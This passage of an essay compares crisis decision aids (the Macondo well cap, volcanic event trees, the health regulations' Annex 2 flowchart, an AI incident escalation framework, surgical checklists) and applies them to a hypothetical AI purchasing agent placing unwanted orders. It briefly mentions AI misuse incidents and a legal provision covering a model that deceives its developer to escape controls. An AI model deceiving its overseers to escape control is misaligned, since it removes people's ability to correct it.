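The time limits probably kept the well closed on the first night. The advisers had already agreed to reopen it, and Cook persuaded the officials by pointing to what both sides had accepted before anyone saw the reading. However, participants gave this account after the test had succeeded, and BP was also pressing to keep the well closed, so the officials might have waited even without the limits.

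The middle band mattered more than the exact thresholds. Analysts had expected a sound well to reach at least 7,500 psi, but this one was sound and fell about 900 psi short. A simpler rule to reopen the well below 7,500 psi would therefore have restarted the spill unnecessarily. The responders took a similar approach in August, when they planned how to lift the old blowout preventer off the well. *Experiences in Supporting Deepwater Horizon Accident Recovery Efforts* (Ratzel, 2011) shows their decision tree, which has two points where work would stop. One is labeled "Tough Decision" and lists three options without choosing between them.

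The top kill is a useful comparison because it also produced an ambiguous pressure reading from the same well. The responders had no comparable protocol for interpreting it. BP settled on a mistaken explanation overnight, and the cap stayed off for another six weeks. But by July the responders also had far more accurate gauges, closer government oversight and a team that had studied the well for a month, so the comparison can't isolate the protocol's effect.

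The protocol gave the responders 24 hours, but they needed experts to make use of that time. Few people could have built a credible reservoir model in one night from a photograph, and Hsieh was the only member of the government's science team with the right experience. If he had been unreachable, only BP would have been arguing that the well was sound, and the government had good reasons not to rely on BP alone.

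If Hsieh's later estimate is right, an underground blowout could have released about 20 million barrels, four times the roughly five million that had already left the reservoir. Reopening the cap would have spilled about 3.2 million barrels over about two more months, at around 53,000 barrels a day, or 0.5 million if ships had collected 45,000 barrels a day, roughly the most they could have handled. Counting only barrels, closing the well permanently without monitoring would have been worthwhile only if the chance of a blowout was below about 16%, or 2% with full collection. With monitoring, the well could be reopened if a leak was detected, so the figure to compare with those limits was the much smaller chance that a leak would go unnoticed until it was too late to reopen.

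There was time for this because oil would have needed days to get through the rock to the seabed. An unwanted order from the purchasing agent reaches a supplier in seconds, so a developer who wanted similar time to react when restarting the agent would have to add a delay, for instance by holding every order for an hour before sending it.

The weather also helped. BP installed the cap during what Hickman and colleagues describe as a fortunately long spell of calm in mid-July. When a tropical storm drove some of the monitoring ships away on 22 July, the responders already had a week of reassuring results, and Allen kept the well closed. The decision would have been much harder if the storm had come on the second day, when the model no longer fit the data.

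The greatest piece of luck was that the well was sound, so the plan was never tested by a leak. If the well had been leaking 3,500 barrels a day, the pool would have reached 14,000 barrels after four days. Processing the images would have taken another day, so analysts would have found the pool at about 17,500 barrels, just within the limit of 20,000. A leak of 13,000 barrels a day would have passed that limit in about a day and a half, possibly before anyone had seen the images, though the responders would still have had several days before the pool reached 100,000 barrels. The plan could therefore have coped with some leaks.

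In early August, BP pumped mud and then cement into the well from the top, which also worked. Tyagi and colleagues still think BP should have delayed the cement. BP could pump mud again if the first attempt failed, but it had only one chance with cement, and nobody knew exactly where the cement would go. Tyagi and colleagues believe the cement trapped a length of drill pipe inside the well, which ruled out the most conclusive tests of the seal. The relief well reached Macondo in September, and BP finally plugged the well. The cautious test in July and the cementing that these critics considered unwise both ended well, so the good outcome in July is only weak evidence that the protocol was good.

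## Event trees in volcanic crises

The officials who closed the Macondo well agreed on pressure thresholds without assigning a probability to a leak. Volcanologists, by contrast, often assign a probability to every branch of an event tree, and some have later compared their numbers with what the volcano did. Their experience is relevant to whether responders to an AI incident should assign probabilities too.

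### From unrest to a single death

*Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (Newhall and Hoblitt, 2002) sets out a general tree that starts with unrest, meaning more earthquakes, ground swelling or gas than is normal for the volcano. The questions at each branch become more specific. Is rising magma the cause? Will it erupt, and how explosively? Will the eruption produce a particular hazard, such as a pyroclastic flow, which is a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash? Which way will the flow go, and how far? Will a given person be in its path, and will it kill them?

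Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its outcome. The invented figures below cover one year for a resident of a village ten kilometres north of a restless volcano, assuming nobody evacuates the village in advance.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Magma is causing the unrest | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It erupts within the year | 0.5 | 0.4 |
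| The eruption is strongly explosive | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| It produces a pyroclastic flow | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| The flow heads north | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| It reaches the village | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| The resident has not got out in time | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| The flow kills the resident | about 1 | 0.01 |

The risk is one in 100. Suppose a colleague accepts every figure except the third and thinks the chance of a strongly explosive eruption is 0.025. The colleague's answer is one in 1,000. Newhall and Hoblitt cite British health advice that people commonly accept a yearly risk of death of up to one in 1,000 if they gain something by it, but generally avoid one in 100. One disagreement about one branch therefore separates a risk that many people would accept from one that most would avoid. (The gap in the village's total risk may be smaller, because the colleague must expect more of the weaker eruptions, and some of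 those could reach the village too.)

The layout of the tree also affects the result. Adding three questions, each answered with a probability of 0.8, would roughly halve the final estimate, even if the questions added no information. Newhall and Hoblitt therefore recommend using as few branches as possible. Wright, Ogburn and Pallister (2018) point out in *Use of event trees in volcanic crises* that one eruption can also produce several hazards at once, so adding up the risks from each hazard counts some deaths twice.

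Volcanologists can start from a volcano's past record. If a volcano has erupted eight times in 400 years, the chance of an eruption in an average year is 2%. If it has also had eight periods of unrest without an eruption, half of its 16 periods of unrest led to eruptions, so new unrest raises the chance to 50%. But many volcanoes have no such record, and the estimate then depends on which other volcanoes they resemble. More than half of the magma intrusions at Kilauea in Hawaii lead to eruptions, compared with one or two in ten periods of unrest at large volcanoes with silica-rich magma.

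Newhall and Hoblitt found that their results usually stayed within a factor of ten when they used only assumptions they thought likely. At Mount St. Helens, geologists had been reluctant to give numbers because the data were sparse. Loggers and safety officials told them that even very uncertain numbers would be better than any they could come up with themselves.

### Pinatubo in 1991

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. Nobody had monitored it before, so the Philippine and American scientists did not know what its normal activity looked like. On 17 May, they showed an event tree to the head of the national Office of Civil Defense and to the commanders of Clark Air Base, an American base at the edge of the danger zone. They estimated about a 3% chance that pyroclastic flows would reach the base, and warned that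 this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

Accounts differ on what effect the tree had. In *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues write that the officials seemed to understand it. They do not know whether or how anyone used it, and they thought the numbers implied more understanding than they had. Members of the team later recalled that Air Force officers immediately found a 3% chance of thousands of deaths unacceptable. If so, a very rough estimate was good enough, because even 0.3% might have been too high for a base that size.

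The evacuations mostly followed a simpler scheme, which the scientists had introduced four days before the tree. It had five alert levels, each defined by what they observed. At level 3, unrest was high and increasing, and an eruption was possible within two weeks. At level 4, unrest was intense, and an eruption was possible within 24 hours. Level 5 meant that an eruption had begun. Only the director of the Philippine volcanology institute could set the level, and civil and military authorities linked their plans to it. Each change of level was therefore a decision point that did not require a probability estimate.

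The director raised the alert to level 3 on 5 June, level 4 on 7 June and level 5 on 9 June. The next day, commanders moved 14,500 people out of Clark. Large explosions began on 12 June, and the main eruption came on 15 June. By then, more than 60,000 people had left. Between 200 and 300 people died in the eruption, but Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 escaped certain death. The US Geological Survey (USGS) says that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives.

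Luck played a part, because a mistaken report of a pyroclastic flow prompted the rise to level 5. The scientists had also treated falling ash as a nuisance, although the hazard maps showed it. About 180 people died when roofs collapsed under ash that a typhoon had soaked with rain. The tree of 17 May dealt only with pyroclastic flows, so better probabilities on its branches would not have helped those people.

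The alert levels also caused confusion. One commander thought level 4 meant he had 24 hours to evacuate. When a day passed without an explosion, reporters complained that the prediction was wrong. The scientists later changed "24 hours" to "hours to days". In 1992, lava began to pile up inside the crater, where residents could not see it. This was technically an eruption, so the alert stayed at level 5 for months, and the scientists probably lost some of the trust they had earned as a result.

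The rules for lowering the alert are worth copying. A volcano can go quiet just before it erupts, so the scheme required a week's wait before moving from level 4 to level 3, and another 72 hours before moving to level 2. An intruder controlling the purchasing agent might also go quiet after noticing an investigation. The developer could decide in advance how many days of normal orders it needs to see before lifting the restriction, so that fatigue from approving orders by hand doesn't influence the decision.

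### Weighted experts on Montserrat

In 1976, authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months, but the eruption they feared never developed. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) recounts how scientists quarrelled in public with one another, journalists and politicians, and volcanology lost credibility. This experience led to a proposal for a formal method of combining scientists' opinions. Scientists first used such a method in a volcanic emergency on nearby Montserrat, after the Soufrière Hills volcano became active in 1995.

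Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. In the version used on Montserrat, called the Classical Model, an analyst first asks the experts test questions whose answers are known or soon will be. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. A well-calibrated expert's range should contain the truth nine times in ten. The analyst gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow, then uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

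Suppose three experts put the chance of a large explosion at 10%, 20% and 60%. The plain average is 30%. If the test gives them weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted average is 19%. Officials who see only the 19% will not know that one expert thinks an explosion is more likely than not, so they should see all three estimates too.

The reliability of the weights depends on the test. With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has about a one in four chance of missing two or more, and could be given less weight because of bad luck. The procedure is also slow. Aspinall reports that such studies have usually taken between one month and one year of work in total, although volcanologists can shorten the procedure.

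Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, checked 110 of the Montserrat probabilities against events. They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. If an explosion never comes, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Of the 75 forecasts that mattered most for people's lives, 83% scored better than an "uninformed" baseline.

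This is better evidence than most fields have, but an uninformed baseline may be easy to beat. If the baseline gives every event a 50% chance, anyone who knows that big explosions are rare will usually do better. The result also doesn't show that the weighted average was more accurate than an unweighted one, or that the forecasts led to better decisions.

The British government was responsible for managing the risk, and the island's observatory recommended changes in the hazard level. The expert committee usually met every six months and reported the chance of death in each zone and how much a larger evacuation would reduce it. Aspinall and Wadge concede that few, if any, decisions can be traced directly to the committee's advice, though most were consistent with it. They credit the resulting precautions with preventing any further deaths from the volcano after June 1997, when a pyroclastic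 flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. The first comprehensive risk assessment came that December.

### Six trees at Sinabung

Sinabung, a volcano in Indonesia, began a long eruption in September 2013. *Construction of probabilistic event trees for eruption forecasting at Sinabung volcano, Indonesia* (Wright, Pallister and colleagues, 2019) presents all six trees that American and Indonesian scientists made over the following year, along with the reasons for their numbers. The scientists discussed each branch until they agreed on a probability, rather than weighting experts. The discussions took up to three days per tree.

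The most likely paths were mostly right about the size of the explosions and how far the pyroclastic flows would travel. In mid-December, the group thought a lava dome would probably appear at the summit within the month, and one appeared within a week. But less likely events also happened. The dome collapsed on 10 January 2014, the day the scientists finished a tree that gave complete collapse about a 20% chance. A small sideways blast, which the same tree had given a 1% chance, followed three weeks later. Neither event proves that the forecasts were bad, because about one in five events given a 20% chance should happen, and six trees are too few to check whether the probabilities were accurate.

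The November tree was also wrong about small pyroclastic flows. It gave them only a 5% chance if the explosions stayed moderate, although such flows had already begun. Early trees took these figures from worldwide records, which often leave out small flows. The scientists also underestimated how long the eruption would last. In May 2014, they put the chance of lava still emerging a year later at 10–20%, and in October at about 30%. A database of similar eruptions gave 75% and 50%, but they gave more weight to the size of the volcano's old lava flows. The eruption was still going in 2017. Taking 15% for May, the group's average Brier score on this question was 0.61, compared with 0.16 for the database and 0.25 for someone who always said 50%. Both forecasts concerned the same eruption, so this is little more than one test. Still, because the scientists had written down their reasons, they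 were able to find out where they had gone wrong.

Putting numbers on the estimates also made disagreements easier to see. In January, seismologists thought an explosive eruption from the vent was close to certain, because the earthquakes suggested rising pressure. Geologists thought it less likely, because the volcano had rarely behaved that way and the pressure might escape as lava. The group recorded 75%, with a range from 50% to 100%. At a workshop in May, two teams filled in the same tree and differed most about the size of the next eruptions. When they compared their estimates, they found they had rated the current eruptions differently on the standard scale of explosiveness. They might have missed this if both had written "similar to now".

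The event trees had little visible effect on evacuations. Indonesia's volcanology agency set the alert levels, and it did not change them immediately after any of the trees. The agency raised the alert to its highest level on 24 November, two weeks after the first tree, and extended the exclusion zone to five kilometres. About 15,800 people were still displaced the following April.

### A threshold for evacuation

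Long evacuations do serious harm even when the danger is real. On Montserrat, authorities evacuated about 60% of the island, and the population fell from 11,000 to about 4,000. Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge (2009), in *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat*, put the economic losses at more than a billion dollars by 2001, though the eruption caused much of this by destroying the main town. False alarms can also make the next evacuation harder. Newhall and Hoblitt warn that people who go home after nothing happens may refuse to leave again, even if the signs get worse. But a nun who worked with the Aeta people living on Pinatubo told the scientists that the Aeta would rather have a warning too early than too late.

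Some volcanologists have proposed fixing a probability above which evacuation is worth its cost, which is a form of break-even analysis. Let *r* be the risk of death that evacuation would remove for each resident, *c* its cost per resident and *v* the amount the authorities are willing to spend to prevent one death. They should evacuate if

*r* > *c* / *v*

Suppose that keeping the village empty for a year costs $12,000 per resident and that the authorities would spend $2 million to prevent a death. Evacuation is then justified if each resident's risk of dying by staying for the year is above 0.6%. The first volcanologist's estimate is 1% and the colleague's is 0.1%, so whether to evacuate depends on whose estimate for the one disputed branch the authorities accept. Both estimates favour evacuation if the authorities would spend more than $12 million to prevent a death, and neither does if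 they would spend less than $1.2 million.

To use the formula, officials must state how much they would spend to save a life, which they may not want to do in public. The formula also omits the distress of leaving home and the trust lost after a false alarm, unless someone adds them to the cost. Aspinall and Wadge report that authorities on Montserrat have never used cost-benefit or probability criteria to decide on evacuations, and that no volcanic region has established what level of risk is tolerable.

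### Whether to fill in the branches

*Scientific communication of uncertainty during volcanic emergencies* reports that most studies of the subject consider numerical probabilities the best way to convey a forecast and its uncertainty. Words such as "likely" hide disagreement, because one person may mean 55% and another 90%. Forecasts that use such words are also hard to score afterwards.

However, much of an event tree's value doesn't depend on its probabilities. Newhall and Pallister (2015) found in *Using multiple data sets to populate probabilistic volcanic event trees* that trees helped scientists focus their discussions, combine different kinds of data and reach agreement. More recent advice from observatory staff, *Guidelines for volcano-observatory operations during crises*, recommends trees with probabilities for framing scenarios, collecting monitoring data and recording what is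 unknown. A team could do all three without assigning probabilities. None of these accounts compares teams that used probabilities with teams that didn't, and most come from people who helped develop the method.

Assigning probabilities is harder to justify in the first hours of an AI incident than at a volcano. The purchasing agent's developer doesn't have 16 similar episodes to count, and it can't spend three days on a tree while bad orders go out. Multiplying five guesses would give the engineer and the clinic manager a precise-looking figure to argue about when they could be checking suppliers' inboxes. On Tuesday morning, they should leave probabilities off the branches and follow the success criteria and time limits.

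They have time to consider probabilities before deciding on Wednesday evening whether to restore the agent. Each person could privately write down a range for the chance that the restored version will send another unrequested order within a week, along with their reasons for that range. If the ranges fall on both sides of the break-even point, the group may learn from the reasons what to test next, or that some people are counting messages as orders.

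A developer could also practise estimating probabilities on minor faults, which are much more common than volcanic eruptions. If its staff gave each of 50 unrelated faults a 20% chance of recurring, about ten should recur. A count between five and fifteen could easily be due to chance, but if 25 recurred, the developer would have good reason to distrust the staff's next estimate of 20%.

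## Decision flowcharts tested on past events

Volcanologists could compare their probabilities with what the volcano later did. A flowchart of yes-or-no questions produces a decision instead of a probability, so researchers can test it by counting how often it gives the right decision for past events. Public health researchers have done this with 175 disease events, and AI governance researchers have tried something similar with ten AI incidents. Both groups studied flowcharts for deciding whether to alert other countries, not how to stop the harm.

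### How to test a flowchart on the past

For each past event, an assessor answers the flowchart's questions using only what people knew at the time. Other people, who know how the event turned out, then judge whether it was serious. Comparing the flowchart's results with these judgments gives its sensitivity, which is the share of serious events it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of non-serious events it leaves unflagged. Both measures are necessary because a rule that flags every event has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

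Hindsight can distort the result. An assessor who recognises the early reports of a famous epidemic can easily call them serious. A quick response can also mislead people who judge the event later. If doctors stopped an outbreak at five cases, these judges may see it as minor, and a correct warning would then count as a false alarm.

### The four questions in Annex 2

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 states, require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become international emergencies. Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a flowchart with four questions:

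1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If officials answer "yes" to any two of the four yes-or-no questions, their country must notify WHO. Of the 16 possible combinations of answers, 11 contain at least two yeses, so the rule favours notification. Officials do not need to know the cause. They can also call an event serious before many people are ill, since the examples that WHO members adopted with the flowchart include infections among health staff and significant risks with few or no human cases.

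A country must report even a single case of four diseases without going through the flowchart's questions: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* directs officials to reassess an unreported event when more information becomes available. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO.

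### The test on 175 disease events

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, drew events from an existing list of 335 new, spreading or drug-resistant infections. They worked backwards from the most recent and found 175 with enough documentation. One investigator answered the four questions for each event, using only information from the time.

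Three outside experts then judged how the events had turned out, without knowing which ones the investigator had flagged or seeing one another's answers. Each expert rated four statements on a five-point scale: the event had a serious impact, it was unusual, it spread internationally, and it led to travel or trade restrictions. If the experts' combined scores supported at least two statements, the event counted as one of international concern.

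| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator flagged it | 44 | 80 |
| Investigator did not flag it | 2 | 49 |

The sensitivity was 44 out of 46, or 95.6%, and the specificity was 49 out of 129, or 38%. A random selection of 124 events would have included about 33 of the 46 serious ones, so the questions found about 11 more than chance. They also spared WHO 51 reports but missed two serious events.

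Edelstein and colleagues consider this a good trade while countries report few events, because missing a serious one could be disastrous. But the rarer serious events are, the larger the share of warnings that are false. About one event in four in their sample was serious. Suppose an AI developer applied an equally accurate flowchart to 1,000 faults, 50 of them serious. It would flag about 48 of the serious faults and 589 of the others, so only one warning in 13 would be right. The developer could raise that share by first discarding obviously trivial faults, as health officials probably do.

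Agreement was lowest on the questions about severity and novelty. The investigator and the panel agreed on whether an event was serious only 49.7% of the time, about as often as if both had answered yes or no at random. They agreed 58.3% of the time on whether it was unusual, 81.1% on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. If restrictions were rare, the last figure means less, because an assessor who always answered "no" would usually have been right. Some of the disagreement arose because the investigator had to predict how an event would develop, whereas the panel already knew. But "serious" and "unusual" are also vague terms. Edelstein and colleagues recommend more specific criteria for both questions, with some room left for threats that nobody has foreseen.

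The panel's four statements came from the flowchart's four questions, so the study tests how well early answers predict later answers to much the same questions. It cannot show whether these are the right questions, and a larger sample would not change that. For example, an outbreak that killed many people in one country might still count as unimportant if the disease was familiar and never crossed a border.

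### When 142 countries answered

Edelstein and colleagues used only one investigator, so they could not test whether different officials would give the same answers. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues had addressed this question earlier, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They sent ten invented events to the national offices that report to WHO, and 142 replied. A panel of seven experts assessed the same events.

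For the typical event, 78% of the offices gave the same answer about whether to notify WHO. They agreed most about events that clearly called for a report, such as a SARS-like illness that had killed health workers. On the four events without a clear majority, the offices split almost evenly. One was a moderate rise in dengue fever, which some offices considered serious and others did not. The offices also often disagreed about the risk of international spread, although Edelstein's investigator matched the panel well on that question, so a group can disagree on a question that one careful assessor answers well.

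The typical office correctly flagged four of the five events that the experts thought a country should report, but correctly left out only two of the four that they thought it should not. (The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.)

About 64% of offices broke the two-yes rule at least once, usually by answering "yes" twice and then deciding not to report the event. This seems to have helped. If it had followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have correctly left out only one of the four events, with no significant gain in sensitivity. This is some evidence for letting responders override a flowchart if they write down why, but it comes from very few invented events, and the offices knew that nothing would happen if they were wrong.

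The Annex 2 flowchart is often not the main obstacle to reporting. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) found that 95% of the national offices surveyed considered Annex 2 always or usually useful, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) received responses from 121 offices. Of those that had ever reported an event, 76% had based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. Yet 41% of respondents said a lack of authority affected how promptly they reported, and 53% said the same of concern about what WHO would do with the information.

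Packer and colleagues finished their survey in November 2019, just before COVID-19. Nobody appears to have repeated Edelstein's test with that pandemic in the sample. Adding it would hardly change the result, because sensitivity gives every serious event the same weight, even when one does more harm than all the others together. Sensitivity would be 45 out of 47 (95.7%) if the assessor flagged the pandemic, and 44 out of 47 (93.6%) if not.

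In 2024, WHO's members added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause to the events that officials must assess using the four questions in Annex 2. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* explains that the change should help countries detect and report unknown coronaviruses related to SARS. Officials can still answer "no" to three of the questions about such a cluster.

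### Eight gates for AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a flowchart for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They borrowed from Annex 2 the idea of a short list of events that must always be reported. They also followed DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, in judging small incidents together if they share a cause.

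An assessor using the flowchart works through eight criteria, or gates, and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means others should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The team applied the flowchart to ten past incidents, asking which gate would lead to escalation and what evidence would have been available at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

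Five incidents led to escalation: a cyber-espionage campaign that used an AI coding tool, the mass production of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two others led to an alert, and three were discarded.

The psychological harm case shows how the gates work. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

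| Gate | Result for psychological harm |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Passes, although nobody can answer this for a single conversation |
| 2. Is the incident outside the rules' scope, such as military use? | No |
| 3. Does it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model or loss of the developer's control? | No |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with other incidents? | Yes, so the team judges them together |
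| 5. Has harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 on a five-level scale? | The team treats the combined harm as severe enough |
| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes, so the result is "escalate" |
| 7. Is there irreversible harm across borders? | Not needed |
| 8. Is it a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere? | Not needed |

The fourth gate is decisive here because an assessor who considers incidents one at a time will miss any harm made up of many small ones. A single conversation that leaves someone more anxious would never reach level 4, and neither would one unwanted order from the purchasing agent.

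The fifth gate is less convincing. Gomez and colleagues report that the psychological harm and the Grok images passed it, although neither reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no method for combining those scores. The framework states that a level 3 incident that crosses borders leads to an alert. Applied literally, this rule would have given three escalations and four alerts instead of five escalations and two alerts. The team may well be right that these harms deserved escalation, but they needed their own judgement as well as the flowchart to reach that answer.

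### Unconfirmed harm and harm without a beginning

One of the two alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let one program act on another's behalf. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but a criminal with the same access might have caused harm at level 4 or 5. The near-miss gate flagged the incident, which a flowchart that counted only confirmed harm would have left out.

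The team argues for acting before anyone has confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. If someone steals a model, for instance, its developer may notice the theft but have no way to know what the thief does with it.

The framework may fail this test in one case. Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and the team discarded the incident, in which nobody had confirmed whether AI had helped. The gate about cause comes before the gate about weapons, which is designed for urgent dangers, so uncertainty about the cause can stop an assessor from reaching it. Annex 2 handles this better because it requires officials to put an event of unknown cause through the four questions and reassess it if the first answer is "no". A developer could borrow both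 features by letting "cannot tell" pass the first gate and setting a date to reassess discarded incidents.

Harm with no clear start is another difficulty. Psychological harm from chatbots is ongoing in many countries, so the question about international spread always gets a "yes". People will stop paying attention if that triggers an escalation every week, but nobody will respond to the harm if it never does. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes, much as banks track fraud losses and investigate when they exceed a set tolerance. The purchasing agent's trigger of ten disputes an hour, against a normal rate of one, works this way.

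A trigger based on change misses any harm that is large but steady. If 500,000 users were in distress every week for a year, the trigger would not go off because the rate would be constant. Developers would also need an absolute limit, and they would have a motive to set it high. The team points out that companies currently measure different things, so nobody can compare their figures or agree on a common baseline.

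### The triggers and deadlines in law

Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, share several of these weaknesses. The two laws set these deadlines for reports to the authorities:

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
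| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |

The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, and the EU figures match the summary of it by AI CERTs, a certification company. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the guidance is for companies that supply or use high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices.

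The criticism about unconfirmed harm is largely right. SB 53 covers the theft of a model only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The main exception to the law's harm requirement is for a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Most of the EU Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm that has already happened. But the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model.

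The criticism about cumulative harm is somewhat too strong. The EU Act's two-day deadline applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of laws protecting individuals that has harmed, or is likely to harm, their collective interests in several member states. That can cover many small harms with one cause, but only if they result from breaking such laws. Gomez and colleagues found no provision in SB 53 for adding incidents together.

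They also consider some thresholds impossible to apply in a hurry. One EU trigger is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a developer would have to work out which obligations apply and what counts as breaking them. SB 53 defines a catastrophe much more clearly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but that definition excludes nearly all incidents. Not every SB 53 trigger requires such high numbers, and a stolen model that injured one person could still qualify. DORA sets more practical thresholds, such as failures that affect more than 10% of a firm's users or last longer than 24 hours.

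The EU duties for high-risk systems will also take effect later than the deadlines suggest. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products that already have their own safety laws to 2 August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter from most of those obligations, but the postponed parts include the rules that define which stand-alone systems are high-risk (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duty will therefore probably have little practical effect on those systems until those rules apply. The amendments also require companies to send some reports to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, including reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose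 model.

Neither law would likely have required the purchasing agent's developer to report anything on Tuesday morning. The agent is unlikely to count as high-risk or as one of the most advanced models, and the 41 unwanted orders had injured nobody. Even a developer with a duty to report should not wait for the legal deadline to decide what to do, because the orders could fill hundreds of warehouses in 15 days.

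### What each test can support

Edelstein and colleagues drew their events systematically from a list compiled by others, and outsiders judged the outcomes without knowing the flowchart's answers. Gomez and colleagues applied their own framework to ten incidents they had chosen to cover different kinds of risk. They had no independent judgement of which incidents deserved escalation, so nobody can calculate the framework's sensitivity or specificity from their results. The walkthroughs were also the last stage of designing the framework, which makes them a weaker test than a trial on incidents the designers had never considered.

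Ten incidents would be too few even with an independent panel. If such a panel had found five of them serious and the framework had flagged all five, the framework's true sensitivity could still be as low as 55%, by the same calculation as for the 300 clean sessions. Edelstein and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 160 events to estimate sensitivity and specificity to within ten percentage points.

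But a small sample is enough to reveal a gap. The psychological harm case alone shows that a scale cannot combine several moderate harms, and testing 165 more incidents would not change that. The influence operations revealed another gap. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado note that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems. A flowchart that relies only on a developer's data could not have flagged those campaigns.

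A better test would need a large sample of AI incidents, two or more assessors, and a panel of outsiders who had not helped design the flowchart. The hardest part would be reconstructing what people knew on the first day, because most public records of AI incidents come from news articles written later.

A developer can test its own triggers more easily, because its logs already show what it knew at each hour. The purchasing agent runs for about 2,500 working hours a year. If disputes arrive independently at their normal rate, a trigger of five an hour would cause about nine false alarms a year, while a trigger of ten would cause practically none. The developer could run both triggers on the logs of past faults. If one serious fault had peaked at seven disputes an hour, only the lower trigger would have caught it. To avoid judging its own results, the developer could ask a clinic manager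 and a supplier to decide which past faults were serious before telling them which ones had set off a trigger.

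## Simulator experiments on teams with and without decision aids

Running a trigger on old logs shows whether the alarm would have gone off in time, but not whether people respond better with a decision structure. To test that, researchers give people the same simulated emergency and vary the aid or the training. They have done this with doctors and fire commanders, and have run a similar test on intelligence analysts. They have also watched nuclear crews deal with accidents that their procedures did not fit. Written aids usually reduce forgotten steps in emergencies that their authors expected. The evidence on unexpected emergencies is thinner, and some of it counts against following a procedure closely.

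### Checklists in a simulated operating room

Cardiac arrest during surgery is rare, so teams may have little practice treating it and may forget steps under stress. In *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues (2024) describe checklists for such crises and their trial of them, first published in 2013. They recruited 17 operating room teams from three Boston-area hospitals. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the teams worked through 106 simulated crises, including heavy bleeding, severe allergic reactions and cardiac arrest. Each team had the checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest.

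Physicians watched the recordings and scored 47 key steps as done or not done. Teams missed 6% of the steps with the checklists and 23% without them. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and scenarios, and for learning and tiredness during the day, the researchers estimated that the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Every team missed fewer steps when it had the checklists. Each team worked both with and without them, so the difference can't be due to better teams receiving the checklists.

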